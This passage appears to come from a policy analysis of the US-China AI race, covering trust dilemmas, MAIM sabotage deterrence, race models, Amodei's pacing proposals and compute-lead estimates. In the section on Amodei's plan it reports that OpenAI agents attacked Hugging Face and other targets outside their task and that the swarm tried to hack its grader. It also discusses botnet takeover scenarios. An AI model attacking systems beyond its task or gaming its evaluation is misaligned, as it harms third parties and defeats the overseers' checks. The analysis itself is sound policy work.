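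This kind of war seems more plausible than a deliberate strike on a data centre, because it doesn't require either government to believe in superintelligence. But slowing down the leading AI laboratories wouldn't do much to prevent it. Most of the danger comes from the way armed forces use AI, and they could automate too much with the models they have now.

### Would both sides rather not race?

Two governments might both prefer that nobody raced and end up racing anyway. What matters is how each would respond if it knew that the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race, to gain the upper hand. In a trust dilemma it would hold back too, because even a country that raced alone would risk a war, an accident or a coup. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with these payoffs for each government. (Their own table prints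 the two players' payoffs in the opposite order from the usual one.)

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that the other side will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). It should hold back if

10p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/9.

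On these numbers, a government needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

The low threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to race alone. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, and a race between both sides were worth 5 instead of 1, a government would need 71% confidence. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests he values winning alone very highly. The trust dilemma exists only if both governments are convinced that AI is dangerous, and a good inspection system wouldn't convince them of that.

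The security dilemma makes trust harder to build, because one country's precautions can look like preparations for an attack. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed control of atomic energy to an international body. According to one study that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the offer as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. American chip controls could have a similar effect today. Washington sees them as a way to protect its lead, but Beijing may see them as an attempt to keep China weak until America has a decisive advantage.

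An American race to build advanced AI could provoke Beijing into pooling most of China's compute in one project. The leading American company would then lose most of its advantage in compute, which makes this the Chinese response most likely to cause America to lose the race.

Aschenbrenner, much like Amodei, wants America to get well ahead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack in the meantime, and that Washington might not care about safety once it had the lead.

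### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed another approach with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hatz notes that they also want America to become more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, so they are not calling for general restraint.

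*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how MAIM would work and answers its critics. A government worried about a rival's project would start with mild interference and escalate if the rival carried on. It could secretly spoil training runs, then attack openly over the internet, and finally bomb the data centres. The main trigger would be "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. Data centres are vulnerable because they are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens, sabotage would stop a project before it succeeded, so it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

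For this to work, outsiders have to notice a dangerous project while they can still stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this as a key assumption. David Abecassis wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he worries that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections have it taking months or years.

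It could also be hard to tell when a laboratory had crossed the line. AI already helps to build its successors at American companies, as Amodei has said, and the trigger lies somewhere between this and research done entirely without people. An outsider would need very good spies to know how close a laboratory was.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This reply is only partly convincing, because deterrence is supposed to stop a country from trying.

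In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could pull far enough ahead to give the other much reason to attack its data centres, since China and America are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, points to a problem that would grow with time. If laboratories learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise both sides not to protect their projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. But the guards and software that keep out saboteurs also keep out thieves, so America would find it hard to stop China from stealing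 its models while leaving its data centres open to Chinese sabotage.

### Why rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of how competition between teams of developers affects safety. The teams could equally be countries.

Each of n teams has a level of skill, set at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

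The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, since the winner's AI is safe with probability s and the team prefers its own by e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

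s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. The formulas for the other cases are longer, but they give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
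|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, as will a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

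Openness may not calm a race. Governments in a trust dilemma need to know whether the other side is racing, but an inspection that showed this might also reveal how close the other side was.

The model also supports part of the Western case for a long lead. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is further ahead can therefore be more careful. But the lead has to come from skill, or in practice from better chips and methods, because a lead gained by dropping precautions adds to the danger.

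The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. In the model there is one race with one winner, all teams are equally hostile, and precautions always slow a team down. The teams can't copy, attack or negotiate with one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic version would include uncertain information and different levels of enmity. Hatz describes a later model, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), in which investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in that model.

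### How much risk is a Western win worth?

The same scoring can show when racing would be worthwhile for the West. Let a safe Western win count as 1, a disaster as 0 and a safe Chinese win as v, which is 1 − e in Armstrong's model. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, the West has a 70% chance of winning without racing and a 90% chance if it races. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 5% without racing and d with it. These numbers are only illustrative. The two options are worth:

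- without racing: 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3v)
- with racing: (1 − d) × (0.9 + 0.1v)

If v is 0.5, not racing is worth 0.95 × 0.85 and racing is worth (1 − d) × 0.95, so racing is the better choice as long as d, the risk of disaster, stays below 15%. If v is 0.8, the limit is about 9%. The last column of the table shows what happens if China speeds up in response, so that racing raises the West's chance of winning only to 75%.

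| Value of a safe Chinese win (v) | Highest acceptable disaster risk if racing brings a 90% chance of winning | If it brings only a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The first row represents the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials who reasoned this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which on this scale means a v very close to 1.

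The disagreement is partly about values, but also about how China would respond. With v at 0.5, a Chinese response cuts the acceptable risk from 15% to 8%, nearly as large a change as raising v from 0.5 to 1. Even if a Chinese project were more careless than a Western one, as supporters of racing might argue, and carried a 20% risk of disaster, the West could accept a risk of only about 17% in its own, because on these numbers China would probably lose the race either way.

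People also disagree about whether there will be a winner. If Arbel and Tokson are right that followers keep catching up, it matters much less who is first, and v should be close to 1. We know least about d. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. But an AI could seek power without causing a disaster, and the survey didn't cover how much difference racing would make.

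### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, is concerned more with how American politicians and companies use the idea of a race than with superintelligence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their argument that each month gained is worth more to national security than any safety rule, so regulation has to wait until America has won.

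Opponents of regulating American technology companies have often cited competition with China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. Even before the current AI boom, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri finds a milder version of this pattern in China, which dropped a proposed licensing requirement for AI services in 2023 but kept its political controls.

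Abiri says the argument works only if a lead lasts, if safety rules slow developers down significantly, and if getting ahead brings more security than those rules would have provided. He thinks all three claims are false, but the evidence is mixed.

He cites shrinking percentage gaps in Arena ratings and test scores as evidence that leads don't last, but those gaps are a poor measure. The American lead, measured in months, has lasted since 2023, though nobody has widened it much for long.

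Abiri's best-known example on the burden of rules is medicine, where the median time that American regulators take to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. This shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that rules impose no burden. He also reports that a Chinese security assessment delayed Baidu's Ernie chatbot by about six months, almost as long as China's present lag behind America. He accepts that bad regulation is expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

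How much a safety rule would reduce America's lead therefore depends on the rule. CAISI took one to three weeks to assess recent Chinese models. A similar three-week test before each American release would use up about a tenth of a seven-month lead, and less if companies kept training their next models in the meantime. Politicians who say that America can't adopt any safety rules because of China are wrong about a rule like that, though they may be right about a six-month licensing process.

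Abiri's claim about security is harder to test, but American models have already caused some harm at home. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, and a longer American lead over China would not have prevented that attack.

Washington also applies the race argument selectively. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is inconsistent with trying to win a race. Some officials may sincerely care more about market share than about having the best model. But if the US can sell H200 chips to China and still compete, it can probably also take a few weeks for safety testing.

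### Misjudging a rival

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap", and Vagle compares the fear of it to today's fear of China. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for America's actual lead in long-range missiles.

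A decade earlier, Americans had made the opposite mistake. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks before. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped Soviet scientists copy the American design, and the US monopoly had lasted only four years. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that developers shouldn't put off work on AI safety until they are close to very powerful AI. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work later.

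Overestimating the Soviet Union in the late 1950s led America to build more missiles. Underestimating it in 1949 also led to more weapons, because the shock of the Soviet atomic test helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb four months later. People have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese AI too. DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors who had thought China was further behind, while headlines about Kimi K3 declared the American lead over when it was still several months long.

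A secret state project would be harder to judge than a published model. Satellites could photograph its data centres, but the pictures wouldn't show what the chips inside were doing.

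## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

Campaigners have called for a pause in AI development since 2023. Dario Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. In September 2026 he argued that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could make a serious accident much less likely.

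Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally unruly swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

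His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
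3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks democracies can't slow down by more than their lead, because otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian). He therefore wants Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China and make the lead as large as possible.

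At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a speed limit under which a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Xataka also reports that Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months.

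### The reactions

Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk agreed too, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities from the public is a different policy from Amodei's and would affect China differently.

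President Trump answered the next day that America was ahead and had to stay ahead. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then hinted that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump hasn't accepted a slowdown, but Amodei notes that a later White House accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China to cooperate eventually but wants to hold back its industry until then. This is a problem for the third step, because Anthropic expects Beijing to bargain more seriously if it is far behind, but Beijing might instead conclude that any agreement would keep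 it in second place.

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. The companies have since delayed some work, which doesn't fit that charge very well, though the delays are short.

Senior Chinese advisers still opposed a slowdown in December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. But AI that builds its own successors could well do both, so Gao and Amodei may disagree less than it seems.

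The bluntest Western criticism of Amodei's plan is Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Leavy says that a country can win in AI either by owning the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both routes. Strict rules on release could stop American companies from publishing the weights of their best models. But a rule for frontier models would hardly affect most American open models, because they are well behind the frontier. Whether the plan would make America lose the race to superintelligence depends on what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime.

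### Would China slow down too?

Amodei's limit on a slowdown is based on the assumption that China would continue at its current pace. ChinaTalk questions this assumption in its December analysis and concludes that the United States could slow down more than many people think, even without an agreement.

Chinese laboratories save time and money by following American ones. If American progress slowed, there would be less new material to learn from.

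Suppose American models fall 10 months behind schedule and Chinese models, for lack of help, fall 5 months behind theirs. America has lost only 5 months of its lead. If f is the share of an American delay that China also suffers, the longest delay America can afford is:

longest delay = lead / (1 − f)

| Share of the delay that China also suffers (f) | Longest delay with a lead of 6.5 months | With 8.5 months, counting unreleased models |
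|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| One quarter | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| One half | 13 | 17 |
| Three quarters | 26 | 34 |

Amodei's rule is the top row. In the third row, America could have the extra year he hopes for.

Nobody has measured f. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes half the gap, but this reflects the progress Chinese models have made with American help, and they might manage better without it than the figure suggests. ByteDance, which says it doesn't distil, might hardly slow down.

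The effect would also take time to appear, because Chinese laboratories could go on learning from the American models already on sale. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent this kind of learning. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

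A more basic problem is that f would fall as China caught up. A laboratory one month behind has little left to copy, so the last part of the lead would disappear faster than the table implies. ChinaTalk's comparison with a cyclist in the leader's slipstream has the same weakness, since the rider behind often wins the sprint. But a Chinese laboratory that drew level would have to find out for itself which experiments fail, with far fewer chips than its American rivals, so it would probably slow down at that point.

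### If American laboratories used less compute

The first of ChinaTalk's two cases is a limit on laboratories' research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the one before. A laboratory that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress.

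The compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage in chips gives a lead of about 13 months. Halving that advantage to 8-fold reduces the lead to 12 × ln(8) / ln(13), or 9.7 months. The last column of the table assumes that distillation still saves Chinese laboratories three-quarters of the compute they would otherwise need.

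| Compute that American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12-fold | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 | 0 |

A loss of 3.2 months is half of the lead that American laboratories actually have, though it would only shorten a 13-month lead to just under 10 months. A second halving would use up the rest of the actual lead. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion only for moderate cuts.

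Tighter chip controls could make up some of the loss. The Institute for Progress had forecast that foreign data centres and smuggling would together supply about 40% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Washington cut off both completely, which is unlikely, America would regain a little over two months under the formula.

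The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than the chips:

- It treats the cut as a single step, after which both sides grow as fast as before. A cap that stayed fixed while Chinese compute grew would cost more every month.
- American laboratories would run fewer experiments and so find fewer new methods. Chinese laboratories would have fewer to borrow, so this would slow both sides.
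- A laboratory that sold less AI would have less money for its next chips, unless the cap covered only research.
- If American companies stopped using AI to automate research and Chinese companies didn't, the two sides would no longer improve at the same rate, and the formula wouldn't apply.

The last of these is the most serious. China's shortage of chips would limit automated research too, but nobody knows by how much.

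### If they released their models later

In ChinaTalk's other case, which is close to what Musk described, laboratories keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because capabilities would grow as fast as before, but American regulation seems to be moving toward this approach.

If every American model came out six months later, the best Chinese models would soon look almost level by public release, and newspapers would probably report that China had caught up. The true gap, counting unreleased models, would still be eight or nine months. ChinaTalk expects that gap to hold and perhaps widen. It might widen because Chinese laboratories would be learning from older models, but probably to no more than 13 to 14 months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap if China were unable to follow at all.

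A release delay would therefore protect America's lead in the best models but reduce its market share. The best model available to ordinary customers might be Chinese for months at a time. ChinaTalk points out that American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. Defenders would also have to wait for the models that find flaws in their software, unless companies gave them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

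The policy would do little about the danger Amodei worries about most, because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. Spies also target unreleased models, and a longer wait gives them more time to steal one.

### What the proposals would cost

In 2025 Scott Alexander estimated a much lower cost for safety on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that such testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, about a thousandth of the lowest estimate of GPT-6's training cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would cost more, so he raised the figure to 1% of training costs and added another 1% for future rules. By this estimate, a tenfold American advantage in compute would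 fall to about 9.8-fold.

By the compute formula, that would shorten the lead by about three days. Even if Alexander was wrong by a factor of five and the rules added 10%, the lead would shrink by about two weeks. He also cites a calculation that selling China the advanced chips then under discussion would have cut the US compute advantage to about twofold. Starting from tenfold, that would shorten the lead by seven and a half months. Alexander had good reason to find it odd that some people who opposed safety rules because of China also supported the chip sales.

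But his estimate covers rules that slow companies down by accident, whereas pacing would slow them down on purpose. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time Amodei's newer proposals would gain. The table's delays for waiting periods start with the delay to full automation of AI research and end with the delay to automation of nearly all office work.

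| Measure | Source of the estimate | Delay to American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules discussed in 2025 | Alexander's 2%, converted to time | 3 days |
| Starting one model's main training run six weeks late | Lifland | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Lifland | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Lifland | 2 to 5 months |
| Halving compute | Compute formula | 3.2 months |
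| Slowing down until the risk is very small | Lifland | many years |

Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which is generous. The delayed training run gains so little because the researchers keep working while they wait.

Each of these measures except the last would fit within a lead of six or seven months, even if China didn't slow down. A long waiting period combined with a large cut in compute might not. Politicians who say that competition with China rules out any slowdown are therefore wrong about most of what Amodei has asked for.

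Lifland objects that it isn't enough. He thinks researchers need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and no lead that America could plausibly have would last that long. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume its research, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he relies less on an agreement. The two men disagree much more about how long safety research will take than about China.

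### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian met several people who said they would be more comfortable with a slowdown if America were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, though the implicit answer seemed to be that a bigger lead is always better.

Qian thinks no measurement will settle the matter, because the fear of losing the lead doesn't rest on measurements. When general tests show Chinese models trailing, people point to China's other strengths, such as electricity or factories, which Qian thinks would do little for its frontier models during a slowdown. If politicians don't address that fear, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. American politicians have so far cited the lead mostly as a reason to go faster, which supports this prediction.

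The best reply is that AI-driven research could make even a short lead decisive. Alexander, who does not oppose safety rules, says that China's advantage in robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence before Chinese ones. The same reasoning would apply if China got there first, so someone who believes this has good reason to fear falling even a month or two behind.

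This is a reason to stay ahead, but not to want an ever longer lead. If AI progress became twice as fast, a lead of just over three months would give the same advantage in effective compute as six and a half months does now. So anyone who thinks self-improving AI will make short leads decisive should be satisfied with a shorter lead.

Qian's question could have a definite answer. America needs a lead as long as its planned delay, plus a margin for error in measuring the gap. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to cause a delay of at most five months. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag in July differed by about four months, depending on the index. The total is about nine months, which is roughly America's lead if unreleased models count. That would leave little to spare, though China would probably slow down somewhat as well.

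### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name sounds more ambitious than it is because Trump's government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese text just says AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

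Both governments published almost identical descriptions of the dialogue and the channel. The descriptions don't define an incident, specify what the two sides would tell each other or give a date for opening the channel. The governments promised another exchange by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting there. In December, the Free Press Journal described the status of both arrangements as unclear.

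The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks comes from a CNBC television interview the next day, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside an account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems.

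Even if both sides accept Bessent's version, its meaning is uncertain. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions but is much vaguer.

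None of these agreements would slow the development of AI, and the trade dispute could undo them. China's commerce ministry says the American chip rules of November violate what the two presidents had agreed, and it has threatened countermeasures. But days later it extended a pause on its export limits on gallium and other critical minerals, so Beijing seems to want the talks to continue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

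### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement to slow down would need far more than a hotline, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. How hard that proof is to get depends on what they agree to limit.

A cap on total compute is the easiest to check from outside, because large data centres are hard to hide. Alexander also mentions proposals for tags on chips that would let governments track where the chips are and how they are used. The tags would also expose smuggling, so Washington already has a reason to want them, but China might not.

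The waiting period that Amodei prefers would be much harder to check. Inspectors would have to know what a laboratory's researchers were doing with a particular model, which usually requires someone inside the laboratory. Embedded evaluators could do this, but even American companies are finding it hard to let them in. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories haven't given their evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. They would probably be even less willing to share their secrets with inspectors who answered to Beijing.

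Outsiders could easily see that a company had delayed a model's release, but the delay would prove very little, because they can't see what the company already has internally.

The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that didn't trust each other. It would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that no single coalition controls. That might appeal to Beijing, since Xi has also asked for the UN to take a leading role. But the institute wants the process to begin before the next major leap in capability, and such leaps now come every few months.

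Inspections strict enough to reassure the United States might not reassure China, because the leading American laboratory has far more compute to hide. If it secretly kept a tenth of that compute running, it would be using 1.6 times as much as the leading Chinese laboratory has in total. If the Chinese laboratory did the same, it would be using less than 1% of the American laboratory's total.

Some Chinese experts want to start with something smaller. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The countries would need to settle both points before the channel they announced in September could be of much use.
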